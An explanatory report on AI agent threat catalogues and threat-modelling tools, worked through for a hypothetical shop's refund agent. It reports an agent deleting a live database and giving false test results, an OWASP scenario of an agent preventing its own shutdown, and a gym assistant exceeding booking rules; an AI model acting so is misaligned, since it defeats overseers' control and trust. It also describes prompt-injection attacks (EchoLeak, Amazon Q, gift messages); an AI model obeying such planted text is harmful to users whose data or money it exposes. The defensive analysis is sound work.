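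The shop should also keep checking its model's output, even though improper output handling is now the last risk on the list. If the order search builds a database command from whatever text the model supplies, it could expose every customer's address. Steve Wilson, who co-led the project and works for a security company, recommends placing a checkpoint between the model and any software that acts on its output. According to Constantin, Wilson recommends this for excessive agency, but it would also help with improper output handling.

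OWASP published the newest revision, *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, on November 10, 2026. It is a guide to controls for systems with one or several agents, and its subjects include architecture, access, supply chains, testing and runtime protection. OWASP's summary doesn't describe what changed from the 2025 version, so a team that based its controls on the earlier guide will need to compare the two, starting with the controls it relies on most. For the shop, those are the refund limits and the restrictions on the order search.

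Updates can also take a long time to reach documents that depend on a catalogue. The US Defense Department has a guide that links attacks to the security controls its systems must have. Nguyen and colleagues found that the guide takes its threats from ATLAS and concentrates on attacks against older kinds of machine learning. It has no applicable control for a tool description that contains hidden instructions. MITRE has since added tool poisoning to ATLAS, but that doesn't help the guide's readers until somebody revises the guide. The shop's threat model has the same weakness, because it copies OWASP's entries as they stood on one day. Somebody at the shop has to check for new versions and decide whether they change anything.

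### Incidents as a check on the entries

Real incidents are a useful test of a catalogue because nobody designed them to fit it. After an incident, a team can ask whether an entry already described the threat and whether a builder who had read it would have known what to change. The second question is harder to answer fairly. Once people know what happened, they can match almost any incident to a broad entry.

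In 2025, researchers disclosed EchoLeak, an attack on the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. A single email could make the assistant send out private data. The attack got past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions and used images that load automatically, so the victim didn't have to click on anything. OWASP's example threat model for an office assistant includes a similar attack under goal manipulation (T6), in which hidden instructions in an email make the assistant display a link that contains private data. But in that example, the data leaks only when the user clicks on the link. The wording was still the same in December, months after EchoLeak was disclosed. A team that relied on the example might train staff to avoid suspicious links but leave automatic images switched on.

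The attack on Amazon Q, a coding assistant, exposed a gap in OWASP's agent guide, which then had no entry for supply chains. An attacker added an instruction to the assistant's public code, telling it to wipe the user's system "to a near-factory state". Amazon unknowingly published the change to thousands of developers, but the instruction did not work as intended. OWASP later added a supply-chain entry, T17, with the attack as its first scenario. The playbook on tools now advises teams to review changes to prompts as carefully as changes to code. The shop can apply this by requiring a second person to approve any edit to the agent's standing instructions or the refund policy.

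OWASP's documents classify the Amazon Q attack differently. The guide puts it under supply chain compromise, while the Top 10 from the same month lists it under tool misuse. Anyone who ranked threats by counting incidents would get a different answer from each document.

Replit's coding agent deleted a real database and reported false test results without any attacker being involved. The first version of OWASP's catalogue already had an entry for harmful behaviour that no outsider caused, called "misaligned and deceptive behaviours" (T7). But its scenarios describe more dramatic events, such as insider trading, a military drone and an agent that prevents its own shutdown. A team building a coding assistant might not have realised that the entry applied to its product.

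The controls for T7 would have only partly helped. One is to train the model to refuse harmful tasks, which most companies that rent a model can't do. Another is to have a person confirm high-risk actions, which could have saved the database if the builders had classed deletion as high-risk. The entry doesn't recommend separating test systems from live ones, though OWASP lists poor separation among the causes of the incident. OWASP acknowledges that work on this threat is "at an early stage".

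The same failure could happen at the shop on a smaller scale. Its agent might refund the wrong customer and then report that the refund went through correctly. A reviewer who read only the agent's summary would miss the mistake. The shop should compare each day's refunds with the payment provider's records, which the agent can't alter.

The weakness at bunq, which Vissers and Van hamme described in 2026, is a fairer test of the current guide because version 1.1 was already available. They found it during a security test rather than after a customer lost money. The guide's description of T6 includes "compromised data sources", and its expense example has instructions hidden in documents that employees submit. The catalogue therefore covered the threat, but the main control for T6, "planning validation frameworks", would not have led a developer to the description field on a bank transfer.

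The guide had a matching entry for every case except the attack on Amazon Q, but the detail that mattered was missing or wrong. Adding more threats to the list would not have fixed that. The shop can reduce hindsight bias by showing an entry to a developer who hasn't heard of the incident and asking what they would change in the product. If their answer wouldn't have prevented the harm, the shop needs to rewrite the entry for its own system, even if the title matches the incident.

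The shop's own mistakes may be even more useful than famous incidents. If a customer complains that a promised refund never arrived, the team can look for the threat in its threat model and check whether the control worked. One such complaint could reveal a lost approval request, which none of the 17 entries would have led the team to look for.

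## Software that drafts the specific threat model

The shop has to revisit its threat model whenever OWASP revises a catalogue or the agent changes, and its two developers may not have time to do this by hand. Several programs can do part of the work by combining stored knowledge about threats with a description of a particular system. Older programs apply fixed rules to a diagram of the system, while newer ones use a language model to write the threat descriptions.

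### Rules attached to components

The Microsoft Threat Modeling Tool comes with a template of component types and rules. The user draws a data flow diagram, and the tool checks it against the rules to identify threats. Microsoft's *Threat modeling tool* gives the example of a rule for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in another visitor's browser. The tool lists this threat for any web server or web application unless the user has stated that the component cleans both its input and its output.

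Teams can add their own component types and rules. The shop could write this one for the gift message:

```
Title:   Strangers' text in {source.Name} gives orders to {target.Name}
Include: source is [Database] AND target is [Agent]
         AND source.[Outsiders write some contents] is 'Yes'
Exclude: target.[One email can refund only one order] is 'Yes'
```

The tool fills in the names in curly brackets, so the shop would read about its order database and refund agent, and a hotel using the same template would read about its own components. In 2014, Microsoft changed the tool to generate threats for interactions instead of single components, which suits this threat because the gift message is harmless until the agent reads it. But the rule works only if somebody knows to answer "yes" to the question about outsiders.

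Developers using *pytm*, an open-source OWASP tool, describe their system in a short Python program. The November 2026 version has component types for language models and agents. Nine of its 114 built-in threats concern language models, including indirect prompt injection and excessive agency, but none is named for memory poisoning or overwhelmed reviewers. A team can supply its own threat file, with a condition that determines when each threat applies. A condition for memory poisoning would be easy to write, but one for overwhelmed reviewers would be harder because that threat depends on how many requests arrive and how long each takes.

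Blank answers can matter as much as wrong ones. One *pytm* rule, about environment variables (settings that a program reads from its surroundings), applies only if the developer has stated that the component uses them. The default is that it doesn't, so a developer who skips the question never sees the threat. Microsoft's rule for cross-site scripting keeps the threat on the list when the question is skipped. The shop should write its own rules the way Microsoft does.

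The *pytm* file can also hold assumptions that exclude particular threats, much like the shop's assumption log. The tool can compare the age of this file with the age of the code it describes. A large gap would suggest that the shop's threat model is out of date, but would not show which assumption had failed. The tool also creates a security risk because it runs the conditions in the threat file as code, so a shop that downloaded a malicious catalogue could give an attacker control of a developer's computer.

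Threagile takes a similar approach with a structured text file, which developers can edit alongside their code. It checks the file against standard and custom rules. It can also ask the user questions and update the file with the answers.

Catalogue publishers can make such rules easier to write by linking threats to what components do. FINOS's draft catalogue for multi-agent systems links *Indirect prompt injection via retrieved or processed content* to capabilities that include "authoritative knowledge source bases". A rule based on that link would flag the shop's order database even though it is on the trusted side of the boundary.

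A notation for AI components seems to help. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) tried three methods, and the one with its own tool and AI notation covered OWASP's list for language-model applications most broadly. But all three gave limited help with agents' behaviour.

### Rules against a language model

Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, compared Microsoft's tool with ThreMoLIA, their own language-model tool. They used two applications deliberately built with security flaws, a cloud application with 7 and a banking application with 63. An expert counted a flaw as covered if at least one threat from the tool described the flaw or the condition that made it possible.

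Microsoft's tool covered 39 of the 70 flaws and missed all 10 in the bank's AI customer support. ThreMoLIA covered 65, including all 10. The comparison gives ThreMoLIA an advantage, because its result for the bank combines two runs and the score has no penalty for irrelevant threats, so listing more threats cannot lower the score. A team could also add AI rules to Microsoft's tool.

ThreMoLIA's results depended on the information its users gave it. With only a data flow diagram, it covered 46 of the bank's 63 flaws. With some project documentation it covered 54, and with more it covered 52. The last two runs covered 58 flaws between them, 48 of which appeared in both. The capture-recapture formula used to estimate fish populations would put the total at 54 × 52 / 48, or 58.5, which is too low by four or five. Two runs of the same model tend to miss the same flaws, so their agreement doesn't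 show that the list is complete.

*A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared threat lists written by people with 56 threat models that six tools had produced for two systems with biometric authentication. The tools did poorly, especially at finding the threats that experts found. How the tools prompted their language models mattered about as much as how well the models could reason.

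*Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* tested OpenAI's o1 and o3 and an Anthropic Sonnet model on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The models suggested some plausible threats that were not on the list, but their work lacked the depth and reliability of experts' threat models. Newer models may do better.

### ASTRIDE

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that drafts a threat model from a diagram of an agent's architecture. The tool adds a category, "A", to STRIDE for attacks specific to agents, such as prompt injection and unsafe tool calls. Three vision-language models, which process images as well as text, each list the threats they find, the components affected and possible controls. A reasoning model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, then merges the lists.

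The published prompt for the merging step contains the three lists but not the diagram. The reasoning model can detect disagreements between the lists, but it can't check them against the diagram. If two of the three models misidentified the payment provider as a database, the mistake could easily remain after merging. Bandara and colleagues also trained the three models for this task on the same kind of data, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

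The dataset consisted of about 1,200 synthetic diagrams, each labelled with its components, threats and controls. Bandara and colleagues used two-thirds for training and split the rest equally between validation and testing. The models' loss, which measures how poorly they predict the labelled answers, fell during training, but at times it was up to three times as high on the validation examples as on the training examples. Bandara and colleagues acknowledge this as a sign of overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely to do as well on new ones.

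Bandara and colleagues also show what the models found before and after training. Before training, one model reported only prompt injection in a diagram. After training, it also reported context poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the information the agent works from, and unsafe tool calls. Both additions are plausible, but a few examples can't show how often ASTRIDE is right. Bandara and colleagues call it accurate but don't report what share of the real threats it found or how many of the threats it reported were false, although they had set aside about 200 diagrams for testing.

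The evaluation therefore shows that the models learned to produce answers more like their labels. Showing that they find the right threats would also require evidence that the automatically generated labels were right. A model could do well on such data by learning that context poisoning is usually listed when a diagram has a box called "memory". A simple check would be to remove only the memory from a diagram and see whether the tool drops the threats that depend on it.

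Training language models for a specific field may not be the best way to improve tools that draft threat models. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) tested eight models in 52 configurations on sorting threats into STRIDE categories. Models adapted to cybersecurity or telecommunications didn't consistently beat general ones. Larger models usually did better but were still unreliable.

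### STRIDE GPT and the payments protocol

STRIDE GPT is an open-source tool that takes a diagram, a written description or a code repository and returns threats with their STRIDE categories, likely effects and suggested controls. *Auspex* (2025), which describes a rival tool of the same name, notes that STRIDE GPT gives its model only brief instructions, whereas Auspex includes detailed guidance on how practitioners work. According to the project's page, *STRIDE GPT*, the tool can also explore a codebase by itself and draws on OWASP's Top 10 for agents.

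Aviv and colleagues made the fullest comparison between such a tool and a catalogue written for one kind of agent system. They had used MAESTRO, the seven-layer method, to catalogue 48 threats to Google's Agent Payments Protocol. They then ran STRIDE GPT once on a description of each of the protocol's five designs. The descriptions covered the protocol's roles, signed documents and security properties, but left out MAESTRO's terms and the catalogue's titles and examples. They also wanted to include ASTRIDE, but found no public materials that would let them reproduce its analysis.

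The five runs produced 124 threats. A second language model judged whether they matched each catalogue entry fully, partly or not at all.

| What the attack corrupts | Full match | Partial match | Missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's understanding of the purchase | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Who appears to have authorised an action | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| The software, tools and parties that the agent trusts | 5 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
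| The state of the transaction | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| The evidence of who was responsible | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| All | 19 | 13 | 16 | 48 |

STRIDE GPT matched 32 of the 48 threats at least partly (66.7%) and 19 fully (40%). The other 13 matches described the central failure but left out or generalised at least one detail specific to the protocol, even though the tool had a detailed description of the system.

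The tool did best on false authority, where it missed one threat in nine, and worst on evidence, where it missed four in seven. The poor result on evidence is odd because repudiation is one of STRIDE's six categories, but some evidence threats are less obvious than a customer denying a purchase. For example, a company required to delete personal data may destroy evidence it needs in a dispute, and a marketplace's name on a payment can hide the seller who set the terms.

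All 124 threats that STRIDE GPT produced corresponded to at least one entry in the catalogue. Aviv and colleagues didn't count false details separately, so this doesn't show that every detail in the threats was correct.

The percentages are less certain than they look. A single run for each design can't show how much the results vary, and Adamov and colleagues found that pooling runs increased coverage. Aviv and colleagues checked all 32 matches by hand and changed one from full to partial, but they didn't check the 16 misses in the same way. Two outside annotators confirmed that the 16 were real threats and not duplicates of the matched ones, but the language model could still have overlooked a match for some of them.

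The catalogue is also the researchers' own work, so the score measures how much of their view of the protocol the tool reproduced. Some misses may come from STRIDE rather than the language model, since the catalogue used a different method. But the tool was given the catalogue's definitions of the protocol's stages and security properties, which may have raised its score.

### Matching a catalogue to code

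Aviv and colleagues also built a scanner that automatically adapts their catalogue to a given system. It reads the system's code, identifies its design and components, and keeps only the threats that could apply. It then looks for each remaining threat using fixed checks of the code and settings, a language model that compares how different parts of the system treat the same transaction, and simulated attacks.

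Aviv and colleagues tested the scanner on a system they built with 18 planted threats. The scanner found 14, while the fixed checks alone found 10. One of the four it missed was a poisoned tool description. The shop faces that attack from its parcel tracker, so it would still need someone to read the tracker's description. The test also gives no reliable estimate of false alarms, which Aviv and colleagues leave to future work on public deployments.

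### Cheap rewriting and invented detail

If software can adapt a catalogue to any system in seconds, a team might not need to choose between general and specific guidance. The catalogue's publisher could maintain one general version, and each builder could generate a specific version from it.

Zisad (2025), in *ThreatGPT*, reports that a language-model tool wrote threat models in 20 to 30 seconds, compared with more than 40 hours for a person, a figure taken from a white paper by the company Security Compass. But Zisad measured only the time, not whether the threats were right, and the 40 hours presumably include time to find out how the system works.

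ThreatGPT can skip that step. In one example, a user asked for a threat model of a "drone delivery system" and gave no other details. The tool listed laser sensors, USB ports for software updates and a customer app as though they were part of the system. It then asked about passwords, encryption and cargo, but in the questions Zisad shows, it didn't ask whether the drones have those sensors or ports.

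A shop that asked for a threat model of "a customer-service agent that pays refunds" could get similar results. The tool might describe an attack on the agent's long-term memory, which the shop has removed, or on a loyalty scheme that never existed, and it would have no information about the gift message. O'Reilly's *Automated Threat Modeling* warns that an automated analysis is only as good as the description it starts from. Invented details make a poor analysis harder to notice, because a paragraph about "the refund agent's loyalty-points database" looks as if someone has already adapted it to the shop's system, whereas OWASP's general wording clearly still needs adapting.

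*ThreatForest* (2026) guards against such inventions by basing its analysis on evidence from the system's code, rejecting threats that mention nonexistent components, and having a human expert mark false threats. The check for nonexistent components would catch the loyalty scheme, but not necessarily a false statement about a real component, such as that the refund tool already blocks duplicate payments. That mistake would be worse, because the shop might rely on a control it doesn't have.

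The code for the checkout page shows that customers fill in the gift message, and the code for the order search shows that the agent receives it. A tool that connected the two could find a threat that the shop's first diagram didn't show. Other facts aren't in the shop's code, including whether the tracking supplier uses a language model and how many claims a reviewer can examine in a day. The shop could have the tool name the file or document that supports each statement about the system, and write "unknown" where there is none. The developers would then have a list of questions to answer before they accepted or dropped a threat.

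Checking a draft for a single agent takes little time. Most of Aviv and colleagues' runs produced 24 threats, which the shop could review in 48 minutes at two minutes each, though hard cases would take longer. It shouldn't generate a new draft after every change, however, because a language model may word or select the threats differently even when the system is the same. It would do better to keep the list its developers have checked, give the tool that list and a description of the change, and ask which entries need another look.

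## General or specific: experiments with people who use catalogues

Software can turn a general catalogue into a draft for one system, but a person still has to check the draft. The shop's developers would have less to check if someone had already published a catalogue for agents that pay refunds. Writing one would take weeks, so it matters how much better people work with a specific catalogue than with a general one. The most direct evidence comes from air traffic control, where researchers gave different catalogues to students and professionals and had outside specialists mark the results.

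### What each kind offers

A general catalogue serves more systems for the same amount of work. Suppose 20 industries each kept a catalogue of 40 agent threats, and 30 of those threats were the same in every industry. They would maintain 800 entries in total, and correcting a shared entry would take 20 edits. If they moved the shared entries into one general catalogue, they would have 30 + 20 × 10 = 230 entries, and the same correction would take one edit. A contractor who moved from a hospital to a shop could also use the same names for the same threats.

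A specific catalogue leaves less for readers to work out. Where OWASP's guide has only "compromised data sources", a retail catalogue could list gift messages, delivery notes and return forms as places where strangers write text that an agent will read.

Providing that help takes time. If a retailers' association spent 200 hours on a catalogue that saved each shop 8 hours, 25 shops would have to use it to save as much time as it took to write. The association would also have to revise it often, because an entry about a particular checkout form goes out of date when shops replace the form, while an entry about outside data in general stays correct.

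A narrow catalogue can also lead a team to overlook threats outside its scope. It might list every known trick for winning a false refund but omit the leak of other customers' addresses, which the shop itself ranked first. A team that recognised its own tools and forms in every entry could easily assume that the list was complete.

### How specialists use a catalogue

For *A new, evidence-based, theory for knowledge reuse in security risk analysis*, Labunets, Massacci and colleagues (2023) first interviewed 20 air-traffic specialists in four groups of five. The specialists had worked for an average of 17.5 years, including 7 in risk assessment.

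They wanted well-defined terms above all, because colleagues who use the same word differently can't compare their results. Some saw little use for a catalogue at the start of an analysis. One preferred to brainstorm first and then use the catalogue to check for omissions, and another agreed that it looked "more useful when used in retrospect".

Labunets and colleagues concluded that security experts use a catalogue mainly as a checklist and a source of common terms, while novices also need it to find threats. They therefore predicted that novices would do better with a specific catalogue than with a large general one, and that experts would do better with a catalogue than without one.

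A novice in this sense may have decades of experience in something else. Several people in air traffic control know a lot about safety but have never assessed a security risk. Likewise, the shop's two developers know exactly how the checkout works but had not heard of memory poisoning until they read about it.

### The experiment with students

In both experiments, participants assessed a remotely operated control tower. Controllers at a distant centre watch an airport through cameras and other sensors, and one controller may handle several airports. The researchers gave participants a list of assets to protect. Participants then had to identify threats and choose security controls using SecRAM, a risk assessment method developed by Europe's air-traffic research programme.

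Labunets and colleagues compared these two catalogues:

| | Air-traffic catalogue | General catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | EUROCONTROL, Europe's air navigation organisation | Germany's Federal Office for Information Security |
| Length | 155 pages | About 2,500 pages |
| Threats | 32 | 621 |
| Controls | 51 | 1,444 |
| Where a reader finds the controls for a threat | In the threat's own entry | In a separate section |

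Independent specialists scored the results from 1 to 5. A 2 meant the threats or controls were not specific to the tower, a 3 meant some were related to it, and a 4 meant they were specific to it. A 5 required significant threats and effective controls.

The first participants were 18 master's students with no knowledge of air traffic. Five pairs used the air-traffic catalogue and four used the general one. Afterwards, each student rated how useful the method was and how easy it was to use.

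| Average, from 1 to 5 | Air-traffic catalogue | General catalogue | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of threats | 3.33 | 3.08 | 0.24 |
| Quality of controls | 3.27 | 3.58 | 0.50 |
| Usefulness for finding threats | 3.64 | 3.07 | 0.02 |
| Usefulness for finding controls | 3.71 | 3.21 | 0.01 |
| Ease of use for finding threats | 3.50 | 3.58 | 1.00 |

The *p*-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the catalogues made no difference. For threat quality it is about one in four, so the air-traffic catalogue's small advantage could easily be luck. Students with the general catalogue scored slightly higher on controls. The students found the specific catalogue more useful, but there is no good evidence that they did better work with it.

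The experiment also did not establish that the two catalogues work equally well. Labunets and colleagues ran a separate test for equivalence, counting two averages as equivalent if they differed by no more than 0.7 points, a generous margin on a scale where one point separates "poor" from "fair". Even so, the quality scores for threats and controls did not pass at the usual 5% level (*p* = 0.06 and 0.09). The data are too weak to support the researchers' suggestion that trainees could, in principle, pick whichever catalogue they prefer without affecting the quality of their analysis.

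### The experiment with professionals

The second group consisted of 15 people from Italian air-traffic companies, who worked alone. Nine had some knowledge of security; four of them received a catalogue and five did not. The other six had no security knowledge, and all received a catalogue.

| Group | People | Quality of threats | Quality of controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security knowledge and a catalogue | 4 | 4.12 | 3.75 |
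| Security knowledge, no catalogue | 5 | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| A catalogue, no security knowledge | 6 | 2.50 | 2.50 |

Among people who knew about security, those with a catalogue did much better (*p* = 0.02 for threats and 0.03 for controls). The published averages, medians and spreads for threats fit individual scores of 5, 4, 4 and 3.5 with a catalogue, and 3.5, 3, 2.5, 2.5 and 2.5 without one. With these scores, the catalogue user scored higher in 19 of the 20 possible pairings between the groups and tied in the other. The participants didn't notice much benefit, since both groups gave the method similar ratings for usefulness.

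This result concerns having a catalogue of either kind. Of the ten professionals with catalogues, five had the air-traffic catalogue and five had the general one, which was too few people to compare the two.

Companies most want to know whether a catalogue can replace a security expert, who is expensive and hard to find. The six people with a catalogue but no security knowledge scored 0.3 points below the security experts without one. Labunets and colleagues could show neither that the two groups differed nor that they were equivalent, so the question remains open.

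The design also lacked a group with neither security knowledge nor a catalogue. Without a catalogue, the six might have scored 1.5, which would mean it helped them a great deal, or 2.5, which would mean it did nothing. The experiment with students has the same gap, because every pair had a catalogue, so the strongest evidence that catalogues improve people's work comes from the people who needed them least.

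### How much weight the experiments can bear

The groups were so small that if the security expert who scored 5 had scored 3, the group's average would have fallen by half a point. Labunets and colleagues also made 18 such comparisons across the two experiments, and at the 5% level about one in 20 looks significant by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap like the one in the students' threats, researchers would need roughly 60 pairs using each catalogue instead of four or five.

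The two catalogues also differed in length and layout. The general one was 16 times as long and listed threats separately from their controls. The researchers provided a 55-page index to make it manageable, but one professional who had no catalogue watched neighbours get "lost in the pages" and return to the same two or three items. Someone who used the air-traffic catalogue found that choosing controls was mechanical after identifying a threat. The students may have preferred that catalogue for its layout, and they might have liked a general catalogue of 32 well-arranged threats just as much.

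The marks measure whether the threats people described suited the tower, not how many relevant threats they missed. Someone who described five suitable threats and missed ten serious ones could still have received a 4. The markers agreed only moderately with one another, and they expected more of professionals than of students, so scores from the two experiments can't be compared.

A specific catalogue can also use an industry's vocabulary and examples without leading its readers to the harm that matters most there. *Security Risk Assessment Methods* (Labunets, 2016), an earlier thesis on the same experiments, quotes a marker who called one professional's threats excellent because that person alone named a threat relating to air traffic, the loss of separation between aircraft. All 15 professionals worked in the field, and five had a catalogue written for it. Similarly, the shop could have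 a retail catalogue that covers familiar checkout forms and still need to ask separately how its agent could harm a customer.

None of the participants worked on an AI system. A catalogue could be more valuable for agents, because many experienced security specialists misunderstand prompt injection and would be partly novices. But it could also be less valuable, since so much depends on how much freedom a particular build gives its model. An experiment on agents could settle some of this by comparing groups given 30 threats written for refund agents, groups given 30 threats in the same layout written for agents in general, and a group given no catalogue.

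### Other studies of catalogue users

Several papers report the same two experiments, so they don't count as further evidence, but they show how much the conclusions depend on the analysis. De Gramatica, Labunets and colleagues (2015), in *The Role of Catalogues of Threats and Security Controls*, concluded that professionals without security knowledge who had catalogues matched security experts who didn't. The 2023 paper reported only "not enough evidence" on this point. *Which security catalogue is better for novices?* (2016) reported that the 18 students found the air-traffic catalogue easier to use, but the later analysis found no difference in ease of use.

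For *Check, Check, Check, We Got Those* (2023), another team, Bergström, Lundgren and colleagues, interviewed 19 air-traffic professionals, some expert in risk management and some new to it. They found that catalogues gave people a starting point, more consistent results and viewpoints they hadn't considered. But users, especially novices, also needed to know a catalogue's purpose and limits. Interviews can show what people value in a catalogue but can't establish whether it improves their analysis, and these interviews again come from air traffic control.

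*An evaluation of practitioners' perceptions of a security risk assessment methodology* examined the use of SecRAM in European research projects. Most practitioners approved of the method but were less satisfied with the process of applying it. Labunets and colleagues describe an experiment by Yskout and colleagues on security patterns, which are reusable solutions to common design problems. Designers with limited security expertise who used the patterns did not produce more secure designs.

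The evidence favours using a catalogue for the shop, but gives little reason to wait for one specific to retail. It also suggests paying a security specialist for a day to go through OWASP's list with the developers, since the people who combined a catalogue with security knowledge did best. One developer could list threats before opening the catalogue while the other starts from it, to capture ideas they might miss if both read it first.

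### A map of public threat knowledge

Sion, Van Landuyt and Joosen (2024) argue in *Leveraging the domain experts* that publishers have put most of their effort into general guidance. Their paper is about privacy, but it also maps security catalogues on two axes. One runs from abstract to concrete, and the other from generic knowledge, through knowledge about one domain, such as cars, to knowledge about a single application.

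A threat catalogue can be concrete without being specific to an industry. OWASP's guide is meant for every kind of agent, but it includes a scenario in which an agent reserves 500 seats instead of one. "Retail agents may face data integrity risks" would be specific to an industry but too abstract to help anyone. So a publisher can make a general catalogue easier to use by adding examples, without writing a version for each industry. The air-traffic catalogue in the experiments had examples as well as specialised terms, and some users found the examples helpful.

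Most public catalogues on the map are generic and abstract. Sion and colleagues say this is because people build them by collecting particular flaws and attacks, then removing the details so that the result applies more widely. Most of the nine threat-modelling tools on the map also rely on generic, abstract knowledge. Exceptions include the support for cloud platforms in two tools and Microsoft's catalogue for medical devices. Researchers have published plenty of specialised knowledge about cars, social networks and machine learning, but mainly in papers, which developers are unlikely to consult and tools can't load.

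The missing detail creates work for every reader. Sion and colleagues cite a study of the assumptions people recorded while using LINDDUN, a privacy counterpart to STRIDE. Some assumptions stated only that a type of threat did not apply in the analyst's domain. If 50 shops each spend ten minutes explaining why an entry about military drones doesn't apply to them, they spend more than eight hours in total on a decision that one person could have made for all of them.

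The map predates the main catalogues for agents, and its positions are approximate. Agents now have more specific guidance, including catalogues for MCP and a catalogue of 48 threats to Google's payments protocol. But the payments catalogue also comes from a research paper, and a shop that had never heard of the protocol would have little reason to look for it.

### One library with filtered views

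Sion and colleagues propose keeping all this knowledge in one library, at several levels of detail. A broad threat would have more specific versions beneath it, labelled by domain and application. A reader in a particular industry would see a filtered view instead of a separate catalogue. The library would also need version numbers, a way for companies to add private entries, and a common format for exchanging them.

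Filtering alone isn't enough, because it can't add threats that the catalogue lacks. In an earlier version of the idea, people labelled branches of LINDDUN's threat trees as relevant or irrelevant to a domain. The labels could hide a threat from carmakers, for example, but couldn't add a new kind of threat that only carmakers face. Likewise, OWASP's six yes-or-no questions can shorten the shop's list, but no set of answers will add an entry on gift messages.

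A filter can also hide the most useful entry. The closest published parallel to the shop's gift message is the weakness in transfer descriptions at the bank bunq. A librarian would sensibly label that "banking", and a shop that asked for the retail view would never see it. The library could reduce this problem by also showing examples from other industries that fall under the same broad threat. Filtering only by industry would be a mistake, because the refund agent has more in common with a bank's assistant than with a robot in a retailer's warehouse.

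The proposal is a research plan, and Sion and colleagues haven't tested whether people find more threats with such a library. The air-traffic experiments are only weak evidence that they would. If the students preferred the specific catalogue because it was short, a filter could give them the same benefit with little effort, but if they preferred it for its examples and terms, someone would still have to write those for each industry.

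### From government guidance to one shop's list

Guidance on AI agents already exists at several levels of generality, although nobody has joined it into one library. The most general includes *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. They published it in May 2026 for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry.

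They sort the risks into five groups: excessive or badly managed privileges, poor design and configuration, unexpected behaviour, failures that spread through connected components, and difficulty establishing who or what was responsible. The first group includes the confused deputy. Each group has a short scenario. In one, which is close to the shop's case, a company lets an agent handle customer support tickets and connects an outside scheduling component without reviewing its privileges. An attacker takes over the component, and the agent keeps relying on permissions it checked only at start-up. From there, the attacker reaches other agents that handle billing and refunds.

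The shop can adapt this by replacing the scheduling component with its parcel tracker. The attack would then take fewer steps, because the refund agent already has the payment tool, so the attacker wouldn't need to reach a second agent.

The agencies' advice to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" is harder to apply. The refund agent reads home addresses and spends money, so a cautious reader would cancel the project, while another would decide that refunds below $200 are low-risk. The agencies can't settle this for every organisation, and their guidance carries a disclaimer that the material is general and that readers should not rely on it in any particular circumstance.

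The agencies refer readers to OWASP and MITRE ATLAS for threat modelling. Later in the same document, they warn that ATLAS and OWASP's list for language-model applications concentrate on the weaknesses of language models and may miss attacks specific to agents. This warning was already partly out of date, since ATLAS had included techniques for agents since the previous September. General guidance may stay current longer than specific guidance, but it still becomes outdated when it describes other people's catalogues.

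In August, an AI assistant changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) linked this to the guidance's general category of goal misalignment and unintended behaviour. The category fits well, but the guidance illustrates it with an agent that turns off security updates to keep a system running. A developer of gym software could have read that example in May without thinking of waiting lists. A specific entry for booking agents could have been "the agent takes another customer's place to satisfy its own user", which a tester can try in a few minutes.

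The gift-message threat could appear at each level like this:

| Level | How an entry might read | Who could maintain it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy for all agents | Outside data can bring hostile instructions into an agent's prompt | National security agencies |
| Catalogue for people who build agents | An attacker uses a data source to change the agent's goal, and the agent misuses a permitted tool | OWASP or MITRE |
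| One technology | A search tool returns text that outsiders wrote, and the model follows it | The developers of the protocol or toolkit |
| One industry | Customers request refunds in gift messages, delivery notes or return forms | A retailers' association, with payment companies |
| One company | A gift message asks for refunds on earlier orders, and the refund tool must allow only one order per email | The shop's developers and refund staff |

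NIST's planned overlays could make the middle of this table more formal. The industry row is the hardest to fill. EUROCONTROL does this work for air traffic, and FINOS has begun it for finance, but thousands of small shops have no obvious equivalent. A company that sells refund agents to many of them would see the same attacks repeatedly and would have the resources to write them up. But it might be reluctant to publish weaknesses in its own product, so a retailers' association would be a better editor, even if vendors supplied most of the material.

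At the bottom level, many companies will have no written list. Kaur, Powers and colleagues interviewed 25 open-source developers about threat modelling and found that many kept common threats in their heads, while some had written checklists for the software they used. A mental list takes no work to maintain, but the company loses it when the developer leaves. The shop's written list should also include what the refund staff know, since they would recognise a customer who repeatedly claims for dented pans.

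Some of what the shop learns would help others, but a detailed threat model can also help attackers. EUROCONTROL kept its catalogue confidential, and participants in the experiments had to sign a non-disclosure agreement to read it. The shop could add the threat "a customer splits one claim into several to stay below the approval limit" to an industry list without revealing its own $200 limit. Other shops could then test their agents for the same fraud, and the first shop would keep the amount, the affected tool and the state of its controls in its private version.
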